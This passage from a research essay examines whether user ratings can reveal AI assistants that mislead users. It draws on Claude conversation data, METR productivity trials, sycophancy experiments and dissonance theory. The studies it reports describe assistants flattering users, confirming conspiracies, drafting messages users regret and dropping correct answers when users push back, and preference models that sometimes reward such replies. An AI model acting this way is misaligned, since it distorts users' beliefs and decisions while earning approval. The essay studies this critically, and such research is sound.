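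Where the potential for harm was moderate or severe, Sharma and colleagues also had the model check for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of all conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, it found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, or about 270, that the user had acted against their own values. The researchers think the true figures are higher, because someone who later regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

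In a typical group of about 50 conversations involving false beliefs, users had come to believe in conspiracies such as coordinated police surveillance, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most still believed in these conspiracies at the end of the conversation, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. In a similar group of conversations about actions, however, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it immediately, including one who wrote, "It wasn't me".

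This fits the ratings described earlier, which were above average when users had adopted false beliefs and far below average when they had acted against their values. Sharma and colleagues infer that an assistant can distort a person's beliefs without the person noticing.

The difference between search, experience and credence qualities helps explain the contrast. Someone who takes advice on messaging an ex-partner soon learns from the reply, or lack of one, how good the advice was. Someone who believes a theory about secret surveillance has no similar way to test it, and can treat almost any event as confirmation. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling, which the user could seldom check.

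However, part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified the two groups. The signs of a regretted action often include the user expressing regret, and users who have just done so are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The signs of a false belief include remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and users who say that probably are likely to click it. Neither group includes users who were misled but showed no reaction.

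A similar problem affects the broader finding that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also got more thumbs-up than average. The grading instructions generally told the model to give a lower grade if the user pushed back, so conversations in which users noticed a problem and objected were less likely to be graded moderate or severe. The study shows that some misled users are pleased, but it can't show what share of misled users notice.

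The authors acknowledge other limits. They don't know how the same users would have rated a more honest reply, so they can't say that the distortion caused the higher ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and a user may have liked only part of it. The authors also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would miss anyone who discovered the truth a week later and complained in a new chat.

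The classifiers also make mistakes. When a person graded 50 conversations on seven scales, the main model gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The screening model wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed cases for testing the classifiers that detect harm that had already happened, and none of those cases involved distorted value judgments.

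The definition of distortion also excludes wrong code and wrong calculations, so the rate of less than 1% in software development doesn't show that programmers are rarely misled about whether their code works.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, the program that stands in for human judges during training, would do better than users. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit replies that could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N of the replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. If the preference model penalises distorting replies, fewer of the replies kept should be distorting as N grows.

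Distorting replies became neither much less common nor much more common. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, yet it sometimes rated a distorting reply above a better one. This result is less worrying than the thumbs data, because users appeared to favour such conversations and the model did not. But the 360 conversations were artificial, and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent. It sometimes treated identical advice as harmless because the reply added a phrase like "but you know best".

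In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during 2025, most sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues can't identify the cause. One possibility they suggest is that better models make fewer basic errors, so fewer people leave ratings to complain about them, and subtler problems make up a larger share of the remaining ratings. If so, as models make fewer of the errors that users notice, a larger proportion of the remaining errors could go unnoticed.

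### Feeling faster and being faster

Experts can also misjudge an assistant they use in their own field. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks on projects they regularly worked on, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI tools.

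The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial was small and the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but even at the lower end AI slowed the programmers down.

These programmers could tell good code from bad and were working on projects they knew well, but they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Whether code runs is an experience quality, but the time saved is closer to a credence quality, so the programmers were much like the patients who never learn whether they would have recovered anyway. The tools hadn't necessarily misled them, since the false belief may have come from their own expectations. Still, if surveyed, they would have said that the tools saved time.

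The slowdown itself is out of date. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones in about 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers declined to take part, no longer wanting to work without AI, and others held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. The true speedup is therefore probably larger than these estimates.

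The programmers' reluctance to work without AI is a reason for caution about using retention as evidence. People would strongly prefer a tool that saved them a lot of time, but the programmers in the first trial thought AI saved them time when it didn't. When people refuse to work without AI, they also remove the comparison that could show whether it saves them time.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR suspects these figures are too high. Its own staff estimated the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. If so, people who know about the illusion can partly correct for it, although we can't tell from the survey whose estimates were most accurate.

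Records from software teams suggest that some of the harm from an AI assistant's mistakes falls on people other than the user. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster. These data don't come from an experiment, so AI may not be responsible for all of the increase. But if a colleague finds a bug in review, or a customer finds it months later, the developer who gave the AI's answer a thumbs-up may never hear of it.

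### Where users do notice

Users are probably most likely to notice that an answer misled them when its result is quick, visible and hard to explain away. For example, they need no expertise to notice that a program crashes, a cake doesn't set, or a train they planned to take doesn't exist.

Users with relevant expertise can check some answers that other users can't. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with medical training may be able to judge whether a proposed treatment is necessary, in which case there may be no credence problem. Similarly, a tax lawyer who asks an assistant about tax can spot an error that would mislead most users. If a company knew which users were tax lawyers, it would therefore learn more from their ratings of tax answers than from the average rating. This advantage wouldn't extend to subjects outside their expertise, such as medicine.

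Sellers can also make a credence good easier to check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the common advice to ask a mechanic to leave the replaced part in the boot of the car. The old part proves that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who knows what to look for can see whether it was worn out. Similarly, an assistant can quote the passage it relied on and link to the original, or let the user run the tests. The assistant's own account of what it did is not enough, because a user who can't check the answer usually can't check the account either.

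## Whether users prefer the answers that mislead them

Users who don't notice that an answer misled them still rate it partly by how pleasant it is. The second premise of the argument is that misleading answers please people no more than honest ones do. Ratings of real conversations with Claude suggest otherwise, but nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest reply. Experiments can address this by randomly assigning people to receive misleading or more honest answers.

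Nearly all the relevant experiments are about sycophancy, which researchers can increase or decrease with a few lines of instructions to the model. They don't show whether users also prefer answers with invented figures or missing caveats. It also matters whether participants came away with worse beliefs or only in a better mood.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged that the person asking was in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with that person. Some participants read a reply that took their side, and the others read one that agreed with the forum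 users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

In the imagined disputes, participants who read the sycophantic replies rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right than the others did, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, with those who got sycophantic replies feeling 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends.

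Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies. In a preprint of the same title that covered two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of these replies about 9% higher. With the third experiment included, the range was 9% to 15%. Trust was 6% to 9% higher in the imagined disputes and the live chats, and people said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

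Users gave these ratings minutes after the conversation, before they could act on the advice and regret it, so the ratings roughly reflect *b* in the earlier model, the share of users who are pleased by a misleading answer when they don't notice it is misleading. If a 9% higher quality rating means that 9% more users are pleased, and the model's other figures stay the same, *b* is about 87%. Misleading answers then score higher unless more than about 13% of misled users notice. If the rating is 15% higher, that threshold is about 19%. These figures are rough because an average rating doesn't convert directly into a share of pleased users.

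The live chats are weaker evidence about honesty than the imagined disputes. In the live chats, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", regardless of who was right. A user who had behaved well could therefore have been told otherwise, and would have had good reason to rate the chatbot poorly. The imagined disputes are a fairer test because the critical reply matched the verdict of a Reddit forum, although the forum's moral judgments can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and found that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

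Asking users whether the assistant seems objective would not solve the problem. In the 2025 preprint, participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whether their chatbot had supported or condemned them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Talking to the agreeable chatbots also made people more certain and more extreme in their views.

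### What a warning changes

If people like sycophantic answers only because they don't recognise them as sycophantic, telling them should make them like the answers less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same sycophantic chatbot. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest version said only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger one added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also warned of harm to people's relationships and well-being.

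The mildest label had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones slightly lowered trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to return. The largest effect was a drop of 0.18 standard deviations in trust in the chatbot's integrity. An effect that size means that a random person who wasn't shown the label would trust the chatbot more than a random person who was about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

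None of the labels reliably changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit, because the margins of error for the two stronger labels' effect on feeling in the right extend to about 0.20 standard deviations, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. But any protection was slight, and the labels left people feeling just as understood and cared for as before.

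A label like this would lower ratings slightly, but the advice would influence people about as much as before, so a change in ratings need not mean a change in how many users the assistant misleads. A company that watches its metrics might even remove the label because it lowered ratings.

### Four versions of one assistant

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both how accurate an assistant was and how much people liked it. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with three personas and a baseline that had no persona instructions. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy before agreement, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence. The "soft-sycophantic" persona was told to be supportive and voice disagreement very gently. The "hard-sycophantic" persona was told to agree even at the expense of accuracy.

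The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. On a general knowledge test, all four scored between 53% and 54%, so the instructions hadn't changed what the model knew. They then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and had a simulated user keep pushing a wrong or different answer. The accuracy figures below are for the model's final answers.

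| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Respect, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.64 higher | 0.78 higher |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.47 higher | 0.71 higher |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.52 higher | 0.81 higher |

The satisfaction and respect figures come from a separate study, in which 200 people each talked with one of the personas about three policy questions, on content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated the assistant on five-point scales. The objective persona averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the baseline averaged 4.41 and 4.26. The differences in the table are statistically adjusted, so they don't exactly match the gaps between these raw averages.

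The most accurate persona was the least liked, but the other three rows matter more for anyone who relies on satisfaction scores. Accuracy under pressure was 51 percentage points lower for the hard-sycophantic persona than for the baseline, yet satisfaction, respect and trust did not differ significantly. The study had only about 50 people per persona, so it could have missed a gap of a quarter of a point. Even so, these scores would have given a company no reason to suspect that one assistant abandoned nearly every correct answer when a user objected.

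An engagement metric would have done no better. Participants averaged 3.4 exchanges per discussion, with no significant difference between personas.

However, this doesn't show that people like wrong answers. The participants who gave the ratings never saw an assistant abandon a fact, because accuracy and satisfaction were measured on different tasks, and a question such as whether to ban single-use plastics has no single correct answer. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this limit. They found that an ordinary conversation doesn't show how an assistant behaves under pressure, so ratings of that conversation can't show it either.

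The sycophantic personas also did little measurable harm. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and the share hardly varied between personas. The main difference was that confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline. That drop could be a benefit if people had been overconfident, but the study can't show whether they were.

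In a second study, 198 people each drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. Drafts improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic one, but their final emails were no better. The task may have been too easy to show a difference, and a language model graded the emails. Still, if people praised for a decent email end up with one just as good as they would have otherwise, it is hard to call the praise misleading in any way that matters.

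Agreement does more damage when someone is trying to find out whether an idea is right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even. Of the participants who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with 5.9% of those who used an unmodified chatbot. The chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted whatever the person already suspected. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" and sees only 4, 6, 8 and 10, 12, 14 will grow more confident without getting any closer to the real rule, even though every example fits it.

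### A choice between three assistants

In most of these studies, each person used only one assistant, so they could not compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three assistants. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed impartial and one looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. The assistants had no descriptive labels and appeared in random order. Participants had three exchanges with each about a personal problem, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

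The sycophantic assistant won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. So at least some participants could recognize the assistants' different strengths, and many still preferred to feel understood.

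Three exchanges might capture only a first impression. In another of their studies, the researchers assigned people to one of the same three types of assistant, or to no assistant, and those who had one used it for twelve conversations over three weeks. They chose topics where the user was doing something of doubtful wisdom, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical support could do real harm. Participants consistently rated the sycophantic assistant as more helpful than the other two, and their sense that it understood them grew over the three weeks. An A/B test that ran for three weeks instead of one would therefore still have favoured it. (The study can't show whether the other assistants would have lost more users, because participants received a bonus for finishing.)

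It is less certain whether these people were misled. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with the neutral assistant did. Cheng and colleagues found large effects on how people judged their own conduct, but they compared supportive answers with condemning ones, so some of the apparent effect of flattery may have been due to criticism.

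### When flattery lowers ratings

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence for the premise. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger, and how to update a probability. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after chatting with an ordinary AI model or a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

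People rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable. There is weaker evidence that they were also somewhat less willing to use it again, from a question where their answer could have real consequences. If misleading answers please people less even before anyone notices a problem, *b* is below *a*, and misleading users always lowers an assistant's score.

The ordinary model also improved people's decisions, although it was itself sycophantic and gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. On average, the conversations moved people away from that leaning by 0.22 standard deviations and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chats would push people further towards their initial view. An agreeable assistant can evidently tell people enough they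 didn't know to outweigh its bias, at least when a decision depends on information.

Other studies also found that heavy flattery lowers trust. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people conflicts at work or in private life, with AI replies at five levels from critical to gushing. Participants trusted the assistant most, and thought it most competent, when its replies were neutral or mildly supportive. Both ratings were lower when it took the user's side outright or was critical. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people read other users' conversations with chatbots. The more a chatbot seemed to fawn, the less readers trusted it and the lower they rated its information. But their trust was unrelated to how uncritically the chatbot agreed with the user.

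Both of these studies used onlookers or scripted situations, and people may well be quicker to spot flattery when it is aimed at someone else. Yu and Rau also found an exception in conflicts about personal relationships, where the most gushing replies came across as warmer again. Such conflicts are close to the subject where Claude's conversations most often had the potential to distort users' beliefs or actions.

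The studies compared different levels of agreeableness, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred approval to disapproval. Naveed and Fain found that people were much more satisfied with an ordinary assistant than with an objective one, but that making the assistant even more agreeable did not increase satisfaction. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people preferred an ordinary assistant to a much more sycophantic one. Their ordinary assistant was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models they checked. These findings suggest that ratings rise as an assistant becomes more agreeable, level off around where current products are, and then fall.

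If that is right, the second premise is true of gross flattery and false of the ordinary kind. Poor ratings might warn a company about an assistant that calls every idea brilliant. They would not warn it about one that leaves out an awkward objection, and could favour that assistant over a franker one. (What happens when developers also train on such ratings is a separate matter.)

### Tone or accuracy

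One objection is that people may dislike a cold manner, not accuracy. Patients who complain when a doctor gives bad news brusquely aren't asking to be lied to. Perhaps the objective assistants in these experiments were brusque. If so, a warm and honest assistant would score as well as a sycophantic one, and the premise would still hold.

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't answer the objection, because their instructions changed tone and agreement together. The objective persona's lowest average was for respect, as one would expect if its tone was at fault. Three other experiments come closer to separating tone from agreement.

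| Experiment | How the researchers handled tone | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined disputes | Wrote supportive and critical replies in both a warm and a machine-like style | The verdict affected ratings much more than the style did |
| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, choice of three | Gave all three assistants the same instructions on tone | Most people chose the sycophantic assistant |
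| Sun and Wang, driverless cars | Varied praise and agreement separately | Agreement raised trust without praise and lowered it with praise |

In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a friendly style made no detectable difference to whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. It also had little effect on ratings, except that supportive replies gained less moral trust when they were warm. This suggests that people didn't prefer supportive replies only because critical ones seemed cold, since making the critical replies warm should then have closed most of the gap in ratings.

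The choice between three assistants is a less clean test. The researchers produced the neutral assistant's replies in two steps, using a model in the second to remove any remaining validating language. That may have removed some warmth too, regardless of the instructions on tone. It is doubtful that anyone could remove all the validation from a reply without changing its tone.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either shifted toward their opinion or kept presenting both sides. Its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Participants found the neutral chatbot more authentic when it agreed with them (4.09 on a seven-point scale) than when it stayed balanced (3.71). When the chatbot praised them, the order reversed (3.55 for agreeing, 4.03 for staying balanced). Trust followed the same pattern. The differences are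 modest and the groups were small, so the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight.

The pattern is still worrying because plain agreement is harder to see through than agreement with compliments. One participant who talked to the neutral, agreeing chatbot thought it agreed because his points were good, not because of how it was programmed. Among people who started with a clear opinion, 73% of those who talked to this chatbot kept or strengthened that opinion, compared with 57% of those who talked to the neutral, balanced one. Average attitudes barely moved, though, so the chatbot mostly confirmed what people already thought.

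The objection is therefore partly right, because manner affects ratings. Some participants in Sun and Wang's study liked a chatbot that acknowledged their view and then challenged it. But people still preferred agreement when the researchers controlled for tone, so a kinder manner would probably weaken that preference without eliminating it. A pleasant manner can also make bad advice more acceptable. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was worse.

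Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but that the one-sided selection of facts made their views more extreme and more certain. A developer could in principle build an assistant that validates users and presents the facts fairly. Users might like it just as much as one that validates them and slants the facts, in which case their ratings would not distinguish the two.

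## Dissonance reduction: whether users who notice lower their ratings

The third premise of the argument is that users who notice that an assistant has misled them rate it lower. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They had 123 students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and the researchers revealed the right answer after each discussion.

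Afterwards, the students rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in real life, on a scale from 1 to 7. The always-wrong assistant averaged 2.5 and the always-right one 4.1, so the premise held for an assistant that was always wrong. But the half-wrong assistant averaged 3.9, even though students knew that it made more mistakes. They rated how often it said incorrect things at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for the always-right assistant. With only about 40 students per group, the experiment could have missed a modest drop in ratings. Still, students seem to have forgiven many errors that they had noticed.

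These students had not chosen the assistant, paid for it or recommended it to anyone. Psychologists have long argued that people who have chosen, bought or recommended a product are even more forgiving, because admitting that it is bad would mean admitting that they made a mistake.

### The theory and two classic experiments

Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding two beliefs that don't fit together, or of acting against what one believes. In his 1962 article *Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger compares it to hunger because it drives people to relieve it. They may do so by changing their behaviour or their opinion, or by distorting what they perceive.

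Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treat the amount of dissonance as a function of

$$\frac{D}{D + C}$$

where *D* is the sum of everything that conflicts with what the person did and *C* is the sum of everything that supports it. Suppose someone praises a film they found boring, and the conflict has a weight of 4. If their only reason was mild politeness, with a weight of 1, the ratio is 0.8. If they did it to keep their job, with a weight of 12, it is 0.25. The theory therefore makes a surprising prediction, which is that people with a weak reason for saying something they don't believe will change their minds more than people with a strong one.

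To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Later, an interviewer asked all the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had told nobody that the tasks were fun, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1. Each group had 20 students.

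The other classic experiment is about choosing between products. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956), 225 women rated eight household goods, including a toaster and a portable radio, on an eight-point scale. Most then chose one of two goods to keep, and later rated all eight again. When the two goods had started out with similar ratings, the chosen one rose by 0.26 points and the rejected one fell by 0.66. (Brehm had corrected these figures for the drift that occurs whenever people rate something twice.)

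Only the fall in ratings of the rejected option was statistically significant. This matters because satisfaction metrics usually measure opinions of the product a person uses. Someone who chose Claude and later thinks less of Gemini doesn't necessarily rate Claude higher.

However, some of the women also read a report on the good and bad points of the item they had chosen. After a close choice, their rating of that item rose by 0.38 points, which was significant. Another 30 women received an item as a gift and read the same kind of report, but their ratings didn't change on average. Brehm concluded that people valued an item more because they had chosen it, not merely because they owned it.

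### From a wrong answer to a good rating

Suppose someone pays $20 a month for an assistant and has persuaded their brother to subscribe too. The assistant advised them to let their travel insurance lapse because their bank card would cover them, and they did. Then a friend mentions that such cards only cover trips bought with the card. This conflicts with the user's decisions to pay for the assistant, recommend it and follow its advice.

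The easiest response is to discount the sign. The user might assume, for example, that the friend has a different card. If they check no further, they never conclude that the assistant was wrong, and they remain uninsured.

If the bank confirms what the friend said, the user will know the answer was wrong but may blame themselves, rather than the assistant, for not saying which card they had. There is a little evidence that people explain errors this way. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people read scripted chats in which a chatbot made a mistake and apologised. When it got the time of a reservation wrong, about 12% of responses attributed the mistake to human error, such as unclear input, and about 18% called it minor. But the participants were onlookers with no decision of their own to defend.

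The user may also place more value on the assistant's other help. They might think of all the letters it has improved and decide that one mistake about insurance hardly matters.

In the earlier model of ratings, discounting the sign lowers *d*, the share of misled users who notice. The other two responses raise *c*, the share of those users who are pleased with the answer anyway. Suppose 20% of misled users see a sign that the answer was wrong. With the model's original figures, a misleading answer scores 74%, compared with 80% for an honest one. If half of those users explain the sign away, *d* falls to 10%, and if the rest are more forgiving, *c* might rise from 0.30 to 0.60. The misleading answer would then score 82.5%, higher than the honest answer's 80%.

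But the user could also resolve the conflict by cancelling the subscription, warning the brother and buying insurance. Presumably people tend to choose the easiest option, and the more they have staked on the assistant, the harder it is to admit that it was wrong.

In the experiment with the dull tasks, the $20 reduced dissonance by giving students a reason for what they said. A subscription fee increases dissonance because the user pays it. The equivalent of the $20 would be an outside reason to use the assistant, such as an order from an employer. The theory therefore predicts that people whose employer makes them use an assistant will judge it more candidly than people who chose it themselves.

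Some weak evidence from AI users counts against dissonance reduction. Many of the users whom Sharma and colleagues found sending messages drafted by Claude regretted them at once. The theory would predict that people defend the messages they send, because a message is hard to take back. The evidence is weak because the search relied partly on signs of regret, so it missed anyone who did defend the message.

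Users who blame themselves for an AI's failure may still avoid the product afterwards. *Falling out with AI-buddies* (2025) found that when an AI failed people who treated it as a partner, they felt less capable, which made them less willing to use it again.

### Doubts about the experiments

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) explains a statistical flaw in the experiment with household goods. A first rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes a thing, and a later choice gives more information. Suppose two people each rate a toaster slightly above a lamp. The one who then chooses the toaster probably liked it more than the first rating showed, and the one who chooses the lamp probably liked the toaster less. If both rate the goods again, the one who chose the toaster will tend to rate it further above the lamp, even if neither person has changed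 their mind.

Brehm left out 48 women who chose the item they had rated lower, but couldn't leave out similar women from the gift group, because no one in that group made a choice. That alone could make choosers seem to grow fonder of what they chose. But Brehm checked the data from the 48 and reported that leaving them out couldn't explain the main results.

Chen and Risen tested their explanation on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh and ninth favourites before the second ranking, and the other half chose only afterwards. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places among students who chose before the second ranking, and by 1.75 places among those who chose afterwards, whose choice could not have affected their rankings. The difference between the groups was not significant, so the experiment gave no clear evidence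 that choosing had changed anyone's preferences.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem behind this criticism holds in a particular case but not in general. Later researchers have also designed experiments that avoid the flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. They found that choosing changes preferences by about 0.40 standard deviations, and saw no sign that unpublished failures had inflated the figure. But the effect may not extend to every kind of decision. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large online experiment on choices involving risk, found no support for it.

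The design that began with the $1 and $20 payments has fared worse. Later versions dropped the payments and varied how free people felt to refuse. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of these versions in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 3,822 students in the main analysis. One group was reminded that they were free to refuse, then wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. A second group was told to write arguments for the same policy, and a third wrote about other policies.

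Dissonance theory predicts that the students who felt free to refuse would change their opinions most, since they couldn't tell themselves that they had no choice. Their support for the policy averaged 2.60 on a nine-point scale, compared with 2.66 for those who wrote under instruction and 2.14 for the third group, which didn't argue for the policy. Arguing for the policy shifted opinions slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but freedom to refuse made no difference.

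The students who argued against their own views did feel more uncomfortable than the third group. But among those who felt free to refuse, the more uncomfortable ones supported the policy less. If people changed their minds to relieve the discomfort, they should have supported it more. Vaidis and colleagues couldn't rule out that the students had instead persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments.

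It is still reasonable to believe that people can come to like something somewhat more after choosing it, and to agree with a position somewhat more after arguing for it. Someone who picks an assistant and then recommends it to colleagues has done both. There is much less reason to believe that discomfort causes these effects, or that they are as large as the early experiments suggested. When interpreting satisfaction scores, the size of the effects matters more than their cause, since self-persuasion would inflate a rating just as discomfort would. But these experiments didn't test what happens when people rely on a product and then learn it was wrong.

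### Other reasons for the same ratings

Users who notice errors and still give high ratings may be judging the product accurately. If an assistant saves someone five hours a week and misleads them twice a year about things they can easily put right, four stars out of five is a fair rating. Users who seem to be inflating the assistant's other benefits to make up for its errors may be valuing those benefits correctly. The students who forgave the half-wrong assistant had nothing to defend, so leniency alone is not evidence of dissonance.

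Users may also have adjusted their expectations. In a model that the marketing researcher Richard Oliver published in 1980, satisfaction depends on what customers expected and on whether the product was better or worse than that. A new user who expects nine out of ten answers to be right will be disappointed to find that only seven are. If they expect only seven a few months later, they will no longer be disappointed, although they are misled just as often. Their rating may not recover completely, because in Oliver's model low expectations also lower satisfaction.

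Embarrassment could also keep ratings high. A manager who told the board that an assistant was reliable may learn that it isn't and still rate it well in a survey that carries their name. This differs from dissonance reduction because the manager still knows the assistant is unreliable.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict different results in other comparisons.

| Explanation | What to compare | Result that would support it |
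|---|---|---|
| Real quality | Users' ratings and experts' checks of the same answers | Ratings are high where experts find few errors, and low where they find many |
| Dissonance | Anonymous ratings from people who chose the assistant and people who received it at random | People who chose it rate it higher |
| Adjusted expectations | New and long-standing users who had no say in the choice, judging the same wrong answer | Long-standing users are more lenient |
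| Embarrassment | Named and anonymous ratings from people who chose the assistant | Named ratings are higher |

People who choose an assistant may rate it higher because their work suits it better, rather than to reduce dissonance. The fairest comparison is with people who would have chosen the same assistant but weren't given the choice.

Comparing users' ratings before and after they pay has the flaw that Chen and Risen described. Suppose free users all rate an assistant 4 out of 5, but half actually like it enough for a 5 and the other half only enough for a 3. If 30% of the first half and 10% of the second half subscribe, three-quarters of the subscribers come from the first half. If their second ratings reflect how much they actually like it, the subscribers' average rises from 4 to 4.5 after payment, even though nobody has changed their mind.

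A company could avoid this by offering free users a subscription at $20 a month and, once they have agreed, randomly waiving the fee for half of them. Both groups were willing to pay, so a difference in their later ratings would come from the payment. By the rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests, about 400 ratings per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is half the effect that Enisman and colleagues found for choosing. Users whose fee was waived may give higher ratings out of gratitude, which would hide some of the effect of paying.

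To test the third premise itself, the company could then tell users in both groups about a real error in an answer they had received. If ratings fell equally in both groups, the premise would hold whether or not users had paid. If ratings fell less among those who had paid, that would be evidence of dissonance reduction, or at least evidence that paying affects people's judgment.

Direct tests of this kind with AI users are scarce. In *Navigating cognitive dissonance*, Ren, Zheng and Zhang (2025) qualitatively studied the dissonance that master's students felt when they used ChatGPT for their dissertations, and how they dealt with it, but didn't test whether dissonance changed the students' ratings. Dissonance might plausibly lead committed users to rate a misleading assistant too highly, but the size of the effect is unknown.

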